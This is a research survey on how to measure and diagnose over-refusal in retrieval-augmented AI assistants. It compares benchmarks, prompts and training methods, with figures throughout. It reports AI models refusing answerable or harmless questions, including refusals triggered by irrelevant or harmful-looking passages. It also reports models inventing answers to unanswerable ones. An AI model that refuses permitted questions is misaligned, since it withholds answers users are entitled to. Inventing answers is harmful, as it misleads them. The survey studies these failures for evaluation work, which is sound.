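A measure that doesn't move with the refusal rate doesn't show whether a system refuses too much. Claude Sonnet 4 had one of the two highest indexes on SimpleQA, 0.52, but refused 85% of the questions and answered 9% correctly. GPT-4.1 had an index of 0.28, refused 6% and answered 34% correctly. Claude was better at choosing what to refuse, while GPT-4.1 gave nearly four times as many correct answers and far more wrong ones. The published code returns 0 for a model that refuses everything or nothing, although the data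 can't show how well such a model chooses. If a model refuses again in the second pass, Pan and colleagues count the response as wrong, which makes the original refusal look justified. They report that most models rarely refuse again.

For RAG, the main limitation is that SimpleQA supplies no documents. It tests whether a model declines questions it can't answer from memory, which is a different skill from declining when a passage lacks the answer. Pan and colleagues did run some tests with supplied passages. The average index for five models was 0.32 when the passages were altered to remove the answer and 0.24 when they contradicted each other, compared with 0.48 for a set of Wikipedia questions without passages. But the altered questions had no correct answers to grade against, so the researchers mixed them one to one with the Wikipedia questions. The two lower figures therefore measure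 performance on the mixture and are weak evidence of how a model would do on a company's handbook.

Correctness is also the wrong thing to measure when answers have to come from the documents. Suppose the handbook doesn't mention parental leave and the assistant declines to answer, but when forced to answer in the second pass, it guesses 16 weeks and happens to be right. The Refusal Index would count the refusal as a mistake, though it was correct under a strict grounding standard. An evaluator could adapt the method by recording whether the documents support each second-pass answer instead of whether the answer is true. They would still need to report the over-refusal rate alongside the adapted index.

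## Which test designs expose over-refusal?

A test can measure over-refusal only if it includes questions the system should answer. Many refusal tests leave them out because their designers were mainly worried about invented answers. If every question is unanswerable, a system that refuses everything gets full marks, as it does on a faithfulness score that counts each refusal as 1.

### Tests with only unanswerable questions

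In *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) introduced RGB, an early benchmark that includes a refusal test for RAG. They wrote questions from recent news stories so that models were unlikely to know the answers from training. They then searched the web for each question and sorted the retrieved text by whether it contained the answer. In the "negative rejection" test, a model gets a question and five documents, none of which contains the answer. Its score is the share of questions it refuses.

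The best scores were 45% in English and 43.3% in Chinese, both from ChatGPT, when a judge model looked for refusals in any wording. These results are good evidence that the models of 2023 usually answered when they should have refused, but they don't show whether the models over-refused, because a program that always printed "I can not answer the question" would have scored 100%.

RGB also tests answerable questions, in a separate test of "noise robustness". The model gets the same instructions, but at least one of the five documents contains the answer. ChatGPT was right on 96.3% of English questions when all five documents contained the answer and on 76.0% when only one did. A one-line program that always refuses would score zero. But the test measures accuracy, so a refusal counts the same as a wrong answer, and the 24% of failures could be any mixture of the two. Counting the refusals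 among them would have given an over-refusal rate with almost no extra work.

Researchers still use the one-sided half. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of turning retrieved documents into a network of linked facts before the model answers. The highest rejection rate, 42.7%, came from GPT-4o-mini with a prompt that restricted it to the supplied documents and told it to decline if they were insufficient.

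The configuration with the same name also scored 87.9% on answerable questions that required several documents. This is only weak evidence that it wasn't refusing too much, because Amamou and colleagues customised their prompts for each task, so the two scores may not describe the same system. To know both error rates, a developer has to measure them with the same prompt and settings.

### Relevant and irrelevant passages in 18 languages

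Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing When You Don't Know*, built NoMIRACL, a two-sided test with over 56,000 questions in 18 languages. Native-speaking annotators read the opening of a Wikipedia article and wrote a question it prompted. A retriever then found up to ten passages for each question, and the annotators marked each passage as relevant or not. Questions with at least one relevant passage went into the answerable set, and the rest went into the unanswerable set.

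The unanswerable questions came from ordinary failed searches. One annotator asked what the AC button on a calculator stands for, and the retriever found Wikipedia's page on calculators, which didn't explain it. The same thing happens when a company assistant retrieves a handbook page on the right subject that lacks the detail an employee wants.

NoMIRACL's "hallucination rate" is the missed-refusal rate, and its "error rate" is close to the over-refusal rate. A system that always refuses scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second. Most models did badly on one or the other. Llama 2 and Orca 2 reported an answer in over 88% of cases where there was none. Mistral and Llama 3 did this less often but failed to identify a relevant passage in up to 74.9% of cases where there was one. GPT-4 had the best balance. A test with only the unanswerable set would have made Mistral look like the most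 reliable of the open models.

The prompt asked the models to reply either "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know" rather than answer the question, so the test measures whether a model recognises an answer in the passages. A model that does this well might still refuse in a real product, and one that does it badly might answer correctly when asked the question directly. The error rate may also be somewhat too high, because Thakur and colleagues cut every passage to its first 375 tokens to save space. If the answer came after the cut, "I don't know" was the right reply, but it counted as an error.

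The evaluation used at most 250 questions per language in each set, which gives a margin of error of about six points for a single language. That is precise enough to detect a model that works in English and fails in Yoruba, but not to rank models with similar scores. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Unanswerable requests made for a particular knowledge base

A developer can't use NoMIRACL to test an assistant that answers from a staff handbook, because the questions are about Wikipedia. Peng and colleagues addressed this with UAEval4RAG, a program that generates unanswerable requests for whatever documents a developer supplies. It produces six kinds:

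- underspecified requests, such as "Is a pet allowed?" with no location
- requests with a false presupposition, such as one for the opening date of a Disney resort in Georgia, which has none
- nonsensical requests
- requests for something the system can't produce, such as a photo from a text-only assistant
- requests that raise safety concerns
- requests on a relevant topic that the documents don't cover

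For the last kind, the program finds recent news related to the developer's documents, writes a question from it, and checks that the passages retrieved from those documents don't contain the answer. For the others, a language model writes a request from a randomly chosen passage and explains why it can't be fulfilled, and a second prompt verifies this. Three of the researchers reviewed 100 generated requests from each of two question sets and agreed with the assigned category 92% of the time.

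A judge model then decides whether each response is acceptable. A bare refusal isn't always enough. If someone asks for a photo, for example, the response has to mention that the system can't provide one. Because one category concerns safety, a developer interested in grounding should look at each category separately.

Peng and colleagues gave each system both 500 answerable questions and 600 unanswerable requests. The answerable questions came from TriviaQA, whose questions usually need one fact, or MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several. The share of answerable questions left unanswered approximates the over-refusal rate by the corpus standard, so it includes refusals that follow a failed search. The next table shows what happened when the researchers changed one component. A reranker is a model that reorders the retrieved passages by relevance, and embeddings are the numerical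 representations of text that a retriever compares.

| Change | Question set | Answerable: answered | Answerable: correct | Unanswerable: acceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o added as reranker, OpenAI embeddings | MuSiQue | 73.0% → 59.2% | 43.6% → 35.0% | 56.8% → 65.2% |
| GPT-4o added as reranker, Cohere embeddings | MuSiQue | 77.4% → 65.0% | 46.6% → 38.6% | 63.3% → 63.8% |
| GPT-4o replaced by Claude 3.5 Sonnet as generator | TriviaQA | 97.6% → 92.3% | 84.8% → 85.2% | 52.5% → 77.0% |
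| GPT-4o replaced by Claude 3.5 Sonnet as generator | MuSiQue | 78.0% → 55.4% | 37.4% → 30.2% | 59.8% → 87.8% |
| Detailed refusal prompt | TriviaQA | 99.2% → 97.2% | 88.4% → 87.2% | 49.0% → 84.7% |
| Detailed refusal prompt | MuSiQue | 76.2% → 51.8% | 52.2% → 38.2% | 55.7% → 90.2% |
| Strict refusal prompt | TriviaQA | 99.2% → 81.2% | 88.4% → 74.8% | 49.0% → 82.3% |
| Strict refusal prompt | MuSiQue | 76.2% → 24.8% | 52.2% → 18.0% | 55.7% → 87.8% |

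Comparing the two prompts gives the best argument for testing both answerable and unanswerable requests. The detailed prompt lists the kinds of faulty request and describes how to respond to each. The strict one asks for an exact answer using only the context and tells the model to refuse if the context has no information or the question is inappropriate. The two look about equally good on unanswerable requests, with scores between 82% and 90%. But the strict prompt left three quarters of the answerable MuSiQue questions unanswered, while the detailed one left about half. The strict prompt was worse on every measure in the table.

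Refusing more often didn't always make a system much better at handling unanswerable requests. Adding GPT-4o as a reranker to the system with Cohere embeddings lowered the share of questions answered by twelve points and improved the handling of unanswerable requests by only half a point. Better retrieval can improve results on both answerable and unanswerable requests. With OpenAI embeddings and a different reranker, searching MuSiQue with a hypothetical answer instead of the question raised correct answers from 44.4% to 52.2% and acceptable responses to unanswerable requests from 53.8% to 55.7%.

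Peng and colleagues also combine correctness and the acceptable share in a joint score, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. This score can hide the over-refusal it is meant to detect. With a plain vector search on TriviaQA, the strict prompt raised the joint score from 76.6 to 77.1 even though unanswered questions rose from under 1% to almost 19%. Peng and colleagues recommend that developers choose their own weights.

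The judge agreed with human labels of acceptability only 81–84% of the time, depending on the model used, so differences of a few points in the last column mean little. The models are from 2024 and earlier, and a current model might follow the strict prompt without refusing as much. Developers can easily repeat the comparison on their own documents.

### RefusalBench's graded defects

In most tests, answerable and unanswerable questions differ in many ways besides answerability, so a model may be reacting to one of those other differences. In RefusalBench, Muhamed and colleagues instead start with an answerable question and its passage, then alter one or both to introduce a specific defect. They have 176 instructions for doing this, covering six types of defect.

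| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Bat" could mean the animal or the sports equipment |
| Contradiction | Revenue is given as both $10 million and $12 million |
| Missing information | The passage no longer names the chief executive |
| False premise | The question is about a company's non-existent Mars division |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, but the passage has two salaries |
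| Opinion sought from facts | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, but the passage gives their sizes |

Each type comes in three intensities. At low intensity, the defect is slight, and a competent model should work around it and answer. At medium and high intensity, the model should refuse. High-intensity defects are severe and often involve a logical paradox.

Suppose a test adds a contradiction to the parental-leave passage at one of three intensities. A low-intensity version might add that an earlier handbook gave 12 weeks and that the current figure of 16 replaces it, so the question still has a clear answer. A medium version might give both figures without indicating which is current. A high version might state that all part-time staff receive exactly 16 weeks and that none of them do. A model that refuses all three is reacting to the conflict regardless of whether it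 prevents an answer. The low-intensity items expose this error, and only they count towards the over-refusal rate.

Muhamed and colleagues give an example of an ambiguity. The original question is when the East India Company took control of India, and according to the passage, it gained a foothold there in 1611. The altered question refers only to "the company", and the altered passage also mentions the Dutch East India Company, so the model should refuse. The example also shows how hard it is to find an original question that its passage clearly answers. The expected answer is 1611, but gaining a foothold isn't the same as taking control, so a careful model might have refused even before the text was altered.

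#### How the items were checked

Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro wrote the altered items. All four models then judged every item against seven criteria, including whether the alteration followed its instruction and achieved the intended intensity. An item entered the benchmark only if all four approved it.

The unanimity rule is less demanding than it sounds. On the single-document half of the benchmark, GPT-4o and Nova Pro each approved at least 99% of the items from every generator, so Claude and DeepSeek made nearly all the rejections. The four judges also agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, with an average kappa of 0.19 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

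A human audit provides better evidence of quality. An expert reviewed 180 items from each half of the benchmark and passed 93.1% of the single-document items and 88.3% of the multi-document ones. If 6.9% of the low-intensity items were really unanswerable and GPT-4o refused all of them, its over-refusal rate on the rest would still be 60%. The same error would matter much more for a model with a low rate, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, whose rate would drop from 17.8% to about 12%.

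#### The trade-off between the two errors

The single-document half has 1,600 items, of which 536 are low-intensity and should be answered. The leading models balanced the two errors very differently.

| Model | Over-refusal rate | Missed-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 4.3% |
| Claude models (3.5 Sonnet, Sonnet 4, Opus 4) | 32–42% | about 11% |
| o4-mini | 17.8% | 21.5% |

A test with only the medium and high items would have ranked GPT-4o first and o4-mini last among these models. GPT-4o's 4.3% miss rate is somewhat uncertain, because the paper also reports that it refused 88.4% of the unanswerable items, which would make the miss rate 11.6%. By either figure, GPT-4o refused most unanswerable items but also made a great many needless refusals.

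Muhamed and colleagues report a correlation of −0.78 between the two error rates, so models with fewer missed refusals tended to have more false ones. They conclude that models must be either too cautious or too permissive. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If it comes from the nine leading models in the study, the 95% interval runs from about −0.24 to −0.95. The correlation also compares different models, so it doesn't establish that lowering one error rate within a model must raise the other.

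Their training experiment suggests that a model can improve at both refusing and answering, so the trade-off between the two is not fixed. They compared versions of OLMo 2, a family of open models, with and without direct preference optimisation. At every size, the versions with it were more accurate on items they should refuse, and at all but one size they were also more accurate on items they should answer.

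#### What the over-refusal figures mean

The 62.8% figure for GPT-4o in RefusalBench measures how easily a small defect triggered a refusal, not how often the model refused ordinary questions. The single-document half began with 100 questions that all the leading models had answered correctly from the unaltered passages, so their over-refusal rate on that starting material was zero by design. The figure is also less certain than one from 536 independent questions would be, because the 536 low-intensity items all derive from those 100.

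The prompt may have raised the rate too. It instructed models to either answer or give a refusal code for one of several types of defect, and listing reasons to refuse could make a model more likely to refuse. A developer could check this by running the low-intensity items with the prompt their product actually uses.

The multi-document half supplies ten passages, some relevant and some not, and errors there shifted toward missed refusals. Amazon's Nova Premier missed 53.7% of the refusals it should have made. No model identified both the need to refuse and the right reason in more than 47.4% of the unanswerable items. This measure is stricter than the missed-refusal rate because it counts a refusal for the wrong reason as a failure.

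The newest models in the study, such as Claude Opus 4, came out in spring 2025, and GPT-4o is a year older, so the rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The method remains more useful, because anyone can use the 176 instructions to generate new items that current models haven't seen in training.

The benchmark also has limits that fresh items won't remove. Real documents have messier defects than synthetic ones, such as two policies that partly contradict each other because different departments wrote them years apart. The four judging models may share blind spots, and all the items are in English. The benchmark also gives the passages directly to the generator, so it can't detect refusals caused by a failed search.

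### Finding which component caused a refusal

UAEval4RAG tests the whole pipeline, so it can show that a system refuses too often but not which part is causing the refusals. RefusalBench tests only the generator. To find the cause of a particular refusal, a developer can run a passage-substitution test, rerunning the question several times and changing one thing at a time. The test needs an answerable question that the system refused and the passage that answers it.

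In the earlier case, the retriever ranked the parental-leave passage sixth and the assistant refused. Suppose the system also has a guard like the one in *MARO*, which replaces poorly supported answers with refusals, and the developer runs each version 20 times.

| Run | Passages in the prompt | Guard | Refusals out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The five retrieved, none with the rule | On | 20 |
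| Correct passage supplied | The parental-leave passage alone | On | 0 |
| Distractors added | That passage and four of the original five | On | 8 |
| Filters off | The same five as in the previous run | Off | 0 |

When given only the correct passage, the assistant answers every time. The model can read the passage and its instructions permit an answer, so the search caused the original refusals. A developer who stopped testing here would fix the retriever and expect the refusals to end.

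The third run shows that it wouldn't. Even a perfect search returns some passages that don't help, and with four of them in the prompt the assistant still refuses 8 times out of 20. Turning the guard off reduces the refusals from 8 to 0, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance. The generator was therefore writing answers that the guard blocked.

The developer should then read the eight blocked answers, because the refusal rate alone doesn't show which repair is needed. If the answers give 16 weeks, the guard is too strict. If they give the sick-pay figure, the distractors confused the generator and the guard correctly blocked them.

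If the assistant had refused even with the correct passage alone, the developer would next have turned the guard off and kept that passage in place. If the assistant still refused, that would suggest the cause was the model or its instructions, and rewording the instructions could show which. "Filters" should include anything that can remove a passage or replace an answer, such as a minimum relevance score or a safety classifier. The developer should insert the correct passage before those filters run, or the test will miss one of the possible causes.

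RGB's noise test resembles the third run. At its highest noise level, one document contains the answer and four don't. But Chen and colleagues kept the total at five, so adding a distractor meant removing a document with the answer. ChatGPT's fall from 96.3% to 76.0% may be partly due to having the answer in one document instead of five. A passage-substitution test avoids this problem by keeping the correct passage and changing only the distractors. The effect of distractors also depends on the model. Amamou and colleagues found no decline for GPT-4o-mini on the same test with RGB's standard setup.

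Any proposed repair for over-refusal also needs to be tested on a question the documents don't answer. The developer might ask whether the company offers paid sabbaticals, which the handbook doesn't mention, 20 times with the guard on and 20 times with it off. If the assistant invents a sabbatical policy in 12 runs without the guard and in none with it, removing the guard would replace unnecessary refusals with invented answers, which are worse. A better next step would be to lower the guard's threshold and repeat both questions.

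One question can mislead, so it is worth repeating the procedure on every needless refusal in a sample. Suppose a developer does this for the 40 that System B made:

| Result of the reruns | Refusals | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the correct passage, with or without distractors | 24 | Search |
| Refuses once distractors are added, even with filters off | 7 | Generator distracted by other passages |
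| Answers only with filters off | 5 | Filters |
| Refuses every time | 4 | Model or instructions |

Improving the search would be the obvious priority, since it could remove up to 24 of the 40 over-refusals. A reader could not have worked that out from the 5.7% over-refusal rate alone.

### Search agents that stop too early or too late

The substitution test is harder to apply to an agent that runs its own searches, because there may be no single correct passage. For example, to find out who directed a film based on a certain author's first novel, the agent has to identify the novel, then the film, then the director. It can refuse at any of these steps, and a refusal that looks right may result from an earlier mistake, such as identifying the wrong novel.

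In *HopRefusalBench* (August 2026), Xie, Sun and colleagues tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, on 889 unanswerable questions of two to five steps. Each question has one bad step, which may come first, in the middle or last. That step may have no known answer, rest on a false premise or lack necessary context.

One question asks which country will host the 2050 edition of the international sports competition that Cuba first entered in 1900. The competition is the Olympics, and nobody knows the 2050 host. A judge model sorts responses to such questions into six categories:

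- A *right* refusal identifies the actual defect, here that the 2050 host isn't known.
- A *premature* refusal fails on an earlier step that has an answer, for example by reporting that the competition can't be identified.
- A *wrongly explained* refusal gives some other specific but incorrect reason.
- A *vague* refusal gives no specific reason.
- A *hallucinated* response answers as if the question were valid.
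- An *exhausted* search uses all eight permitted searches without producing a final response.

The table combines premature, wrongly explained and vague refusals, which are whatever remains after subtracting the other published rates from 100%.

| Outcome | GPT-5.4, no search | GPT-5.4, with search | Claude Sonnet 5, no search | Claude Sonnet 5, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right refusal | 28.5% | 25.2% | 39.6% | 26.8% |
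| Premature, wrongly explained or vague refusal | 2.7% | 2.0% | 13.0% | 3.2% |
| Hallucinated answer | 68.8% | 72.7% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Search exhausted | – | 0.1% | – | 23.3% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude both missed most of the refusals they should have made. With search, even the best of the ten models tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, refused for the right reason only 42.9% of the time. Search lowered that rate for nine of the ten. When given search, GPT-5.4 no longer made 36.4% of the refusals it had previously made for the right reason, and Claude no longer made 42.9% of its own. Search turned far fewer failures into correct refusals.

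The two models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 nearly always produced an answer, while Claude often kept searching until it ran out of attempts, as it did on 43% of five-step questions. Running out of attempts, like timing out, is neither an answer nor a refusal.

A defect was easiest to detect when it came last. GPT-5.4 correctly refused 38.5% of questions with the defect at the end, but only 7.8% of those with it in the middle. One question was about the release date of the first number-one pop hit by the scientist who wrote the *Principia Mathematica*. After its first search, GPT-5.4 had enough information to reject the premise, but it generated another 15,248 tokens and answered with a hit by Olivia Newton-John.

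The setup was demanding, because Xie and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning and didn't instruct them to refuse when appropriate. The judge also counts a response as hallucinated if it expresses doubt but then answers anyway, so that row includes some hedged answers. The judge agreed with a human reviewer on 75 of 86 responses. It was least reliable on premature refusals, recognising only about 55% of them, but the reviewer's sample had very few of these, and the judge may have classified some as another kind of refusal.

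### What unanswerable questions can show about over-refusal

HopRefusalBench can't give an over-refusal rate because it has no answerable questions, but its premature refusals are still informative. If Claude fails to identify the Olympics from the clue about Cuba, it would probably also fail on an answerable question about who hosted the Games in 2016, which would be an over-refusal. The combined row in the table shows that, with search, at most 2.0% of GPT-5.4's responses and 3.2% of Claude's were premature refusals, according to the judge. These low rates are somewhat reassuring, but an agent that hallucinates or runs out of searches on a question has no opportunity to refuse it prematurely.

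A one-sided test can also set a rough ceiling on over-refusal. A model should be at least as likely to refuse an unanswerable question as an answerable one of the same kind. If it is, its over-refusal rate can't exceed the share of unanswerable questions it refuses for any reason. That share is 27.2% for GPT-5.4 with search and 30.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. The ceiling is only useful when a model rarely refuses unanswerable questions. GPT-4o's ceiling in RefusalBench would have been about 96%, based on the paper's lower figure for missed refusals. The ceiling also holds only for the prompt used in the test, so a company that tells its assistant to refuse when unsure would have to measure again.

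A researcher could make such a test two-sided without much work by keeping the valid steps of each question and replacing the defective one. For example, "Which country will host the 2050 edition?" could become "Which country hosted the 2016 edition?" The answer, Brazil, should be in the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that the agents searched. If an agent refused both versions, it would get credit for the first refusal, but the second would count as an over-refusal.

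## Why do systems refuse questions they could answer?

Irrelevant passages, training, instructions and harmful text can each make a model refuse a question it could answer. Researchers have measured their effects by changing one at a time and asking the same questions again. Most experiments use small open models, which need little compute to run and can be retrained, so the results are better evidence of what causes refusals than of how often the leading commercial models refuse.

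### Irrelevant passages

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested whether irrelevant passages make a model refuse questions it can answer from memory. They used simple factual questions in Chinese and Alibaba's small model Qwen-2.5-7B. They first asked each question repeatedly without passages and classified it as known or unknown by how reliably the model answered it correctly. The published rates imply 152 known and 148 unknown questions. The researchers then supplied ten passages with each question. The irrelevant passages were close matches from a search, so they resembled what a real retriever returns when it misses the right document.

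The table shows what happened to the 152 known questions. The counts follow from the published rates.

| Passages supplied | Right | Wrong | Refused | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 119 | 33 | 0 | 0% |
| Ten irrelevant | 22 | 76 | 54 | 35.5% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 150 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

When given ten irrelevant passages, the model lost 97 of its 119 right answers. It refused 54 of the known questions and gave 43 more wrong answers than before. The refusals stopped when just one of the ten passages was relevant.

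Some models refuse even when a passage contains the answer. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) classified 2,588 failures by four small models that had been given a passage containing the answer. Refusals made up 20% of the failures for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 7% for the 3-billion version and 24% for the 7-billion version, so the share didn't fall steadily with size. Because these are shares of failures, they don't measure how often each model refused questions it could have answered. The most common failure in every model was text that had little to do with the passage.

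### Should a system answer from memory?

In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the questions a system "could answer" are those the model can answer from its own knowledge. If a question instead counts as answerable only when the passages contain the answer, all 54 refusals were right, because none of the ten passages contained it.

A model that follows its instructions can score very badly on the own-knowledge standard. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, told Llama 3.1 8B to answer only from the supplied context and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". Given three true but off-topic passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs. When Fasolino removed the passages and told the model to use its own knowledge, it answered correctly in 83.7% of runs. The runs covered only 37 distinct questions, mostly about famous people and places, but the difference is too large to be due to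 sampling chance.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale with ordinary search results. The model correctly named the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team when it had no passages, but replied that it didn't have enough information when it was given retrieved passages that didn't answer the question. Fasolino found eight questions that the model answered correctly from memory but not from the retrieved passages.

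As with unsupported claims in general, whether the model should have answered depends on what the documents are for. A refusal is right when the search misses a company's own parental-leave rule, but refusing to name Kaepernick's team deprived the user of a correct answer without protecting anyone. A developer could let a general-knowledge assistant answer from memory as long as it marks the answer as not coming from the documents. Such answers would count as unsupported under a strict faithfulness score, so the developer would need to count them separately.

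### Training a model to refuse

Zhou and colleagues also retrained Qwen-2.5-7B in several ways, using the same training questions each time:

- *Refusal tuning* finds questions that the model gets wrong from memory and trains it to reply "I don't know" to them. The training examples have no passages.
- *Training with irrelevant passages* adds unhelpful passages to each question. The model learns to give the answer if it knows it and to refuse if it doesn't.
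- *Training with relevant passages* adds helpful passages, and the model learns always to answer.
- *Mixed training* combines the irrelevant-passage examples with others that contain both kinds of passage and always call for an answer.

The last column of the table covers all 300 questions, each with a passage that contained the answer.

| Training | Known questions refused, ten irrelevant passages | Unknown questions refused, ten irrelevant passages | All questions refused, one relevant passage in ten |
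|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 37% | 0% |
| Refusal tuning | 67.8% | 76% | 7% |
| Irrelevant passages | 27.0% | 58% | 23% |
| Relevant passages | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixed | 2.0% | 10% | 0% |

Before retraining, the model refused known and unknown questions at almost the same rate, so its refusals indicated very little about what it knew. Refusal tuning roughly doubled both rates. The model mainly learned to refuse more and improved only slightly at choosing which questions to refuse.

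Training with irrelevant passages improved the model's choice of which questions to refuse. It refused 58% of the unknown questions but only 27.0% of the known ones. The fall from 35.5% to 27.0% is 13 questions and could be chance, but the 31-point gap between known and unknown questions is far too large to be chance.

This training also made the model refuse questions when a relevant passage was available. It refused 69 of the 300, although before retraining it had refused none. The model had not known the answers to 43 of those 69 from memory. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it was refusing questions it didn't know the answers to and ignoring the passages that answered them. For a company assistant, this is the worst result in the table, because retrieval is meant to supply facts the model doesn't know.

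Training the model with relevant passages stopped it from refusing any questions, even those it should have refused. When given ten irrelevant passages, it answered all 300 questions, for an over-refusal rate of 0%, but got 180 of them wrong.

Companies use refusal training in real products too. *FinRAG-12B* (2026) describes a banking model with 17,795 examples of refusals, 22% of its training data. Each paired a question from a real banking conversation with passages that were on the right topic but didn't contain enough information, and the desired response was "I don't know". These examples teach the model to refuse when the passages lack the answer, whereas refusal tuning teaches it to refuse when it doesn't remember the answer. Relying on the passages is better for a bank, where an answer from memory may be out of date. But a model can still learn to refuse too readily from such examples.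 After Trust-Align training, one model refused 65% of the answerable ELI5 questions.

### Refusing above a threshold of uncertainty

A developer can measure how uncertain each answer is and replace the most uncertain answers with refusals, instead of retraining the model to refuse. One way to measure uncertainty is to ask the same question many times and check how often the answers agree.

Irrelevant passages make this harder because they also distort the model's confidence. A Brier score measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy, so lower is better. Qwen scored 0.245 without passages, 0.325 with ten irrelevant ones, and 0.079 when one of the ten was relevant. A threshold is therefore least reliable after a failed search, when a system most needs it.

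Zhou and colleagues tried to solve this with a two-stage system. In the first stage, it measures the model's uncertainty with and without the passages. Low uncertainty without the passages suggests the model already knows the answer, and the change after adding them indicates whether they helped. In the second stage, the system applies a refusal threshold only to questions the first stage classified as unknown. The researchers chose all the thresholds by trying many values on a separate set of questions.

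The next table shows how each method performed when all ten passages were irrelevant. It gives the over-refusal rate on known questions and the overall accuracy, which is the share of all questions that received either a correct answer or a proper refusal.

| Training | No threshold | One threshold | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% / 29.0% | 77.0% / 43.7% | 28.2% / 52.3% |
| Irrelevant passages | 27.0% / 62.0% | 46.2% / 67.3% | 17.6% / 72.9% |
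| Relevant passages | 0% / 40.0% | 24.3% / 68.3% | 10.6% / 69.7% |

A single threshold raised overall accuracy but also made the model refuse many more questions it could answer. The two-stage method had higher accuracy and a lower over-refusal rate in every row. For the untrained model, it cut the over-refusal rate from 77.0% to 28.2%, lower than with no threshold. The model trained with relevant passages also became usable, because the threshold restored the refusals that training had removed.

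The method takes extra computation, because the system has to query the model both with and without passages, and several times each way if it measures agreement between answers. It also works partly by letting the model fall back on its memory. That suits general-knowledge questions, but an assistant that must answer from a staff handbook couldn't use the method unchanged.

### Instructions to abstain

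Developers more often control refusals through the prompt. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* measured the effect of this on three small models, Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The study used 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. Each question came with five passages, which contained the answer, lacked it, or included a passage edited to support a wrong answer.

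The baseline prompt told the models to use only the supplied context and allowed "abstain" as a response. A second prompt added an explicit rule to abstain if the context lacked enough information. A third also asked the models to reason about whether the context was sufficient. Two other methods asked the model the question again without passages and used its answer from memory as a check.

| Method | Refused when the passages had the answer | Answered when the passages lacked it | Answered when a passage was falsified |
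|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | 8.3% | 6.2% | 58.2% |
| Rule to abstain | 20.7% | 0.3% | 41.6% |
| Rule and reasoning | 21.5% | 0.0% | 37.8% |
| Abstain if the answer differs from memory | 66.6% | 0.1% | 13.3% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts memory | 45.3% | 0.2% | 14.0% |

All the figures are averages over the three models and two question sets. Adding a one-sentence rule to the prompt raised the over-refusal rate by the passage standard (first column) from 8.3% to 20.7%. Some of the extra refusals lost nothing useful. Of the 378 answers that the rule turned into refusals, 173 had been correct. The other 205 had failed a strict comparison with the reference answer, though many were near misses.

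The rule affected the models very differently, which the averages don't show. Phi-4-mini accounts for almost three quarters of the increase in refusals. On Natural Questions, its over-refusal rate rose from 11.0% to 43.8%, while Qwen's rose only from 8.0% to 9.2%. Phi was also the only model that gained much from the rule when the passages lacked the answer. It answered 26.7% of those Natural Questions items before the rule and 1.0% after. Llama and Qwen had already answered fewer than 4%, so the rule prevented very few unsupported answers from them.

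The last column is harder to interpret because the study counts every answer based on a falsified passage as a failure, even though the passage contained a plausible answer and the model was instructed to use only the passages. These questions would count as answerable under the definition of sufficient context used by Joren and colleagues. To refuse them, the model would have to question whether the passages are true, and an instruction to check for missing information doesn't cover that.

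Checking the documents against the model's memory reduced those answers but caused the most needless refusals, probably because small models' memory contains too little to be a good check. When the study replaced Llama's memory with the correct answer in the passage check, needless refusals on one set of questions fell from 30.5% to 1.1%. Real systems don't have the correct answer available, but the result suggests that the problem was the model's memory rather than the check itself.

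Larger models seem to lose less accuracy when instructed to abstain. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* tested such an instruction on six models with a search tool. On average, correct abstentions on unanswerable questions rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, while correct answers on answerable ones fell only from 71.4% to 69.9%. Llama 3.3 70B lost 5.5 points of accuracy, but Qwen3-235B lost none. The study doesn't separate refusals from wrong answers, so the lost answers may have become either.

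### Harmful text among the passages

A model may also give a safety refusal to a harmless question because one of the retrieved passages looks dangerous.

*Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* introduces a set of 2,970 prompts to measure this. Each prompt pairs a harmless or harmful question with three, five or seven passages, which range from all harmless to all harmful. The questions cover medicine, chemistry, cybersecurity, law, finance and a miscellaneous category. In one prompt, a harmless question asks for the clinical steps in evaluating chest pain. Two of the prompt's passages are ordinary medical advice, and the third offers a fake medical certificate for euthanasia.

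On the harmless questions in the test set, Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the time and Qwen1.5-7B only 4.7%. Llama refused more often as the number of harmful passages increased. One harmful passage between two harmless ones roughly doubled the rate, and extending this pattern from three passages to seven added another 20–25%. Llama refused chemistry questions most often, then medical and legal ones, and cybersecurity and miscellaneous questions least often. Qwen's few refusals were mostly about finance. The study attributes Qwen's low rate to its being a reasoning model, but Qwen1.5-7B isn't one, so differences in safety training are a likelier explanation.

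Some of these refusals may have occurred because the passages lacked the answer, rather than for safety reasons. The prompt told the models to use only the passages, and a passage about making a bomb is unlikely to answer a harmless chemistry question. A model that refused for that reason would have been right by the passage standard. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows that even harmless passages can cause many refusals when they are irrelevant. To separate the two causes, a researcher could replace each harmful passage with a harmless but equally unhelpful one and count the refusals that remain.

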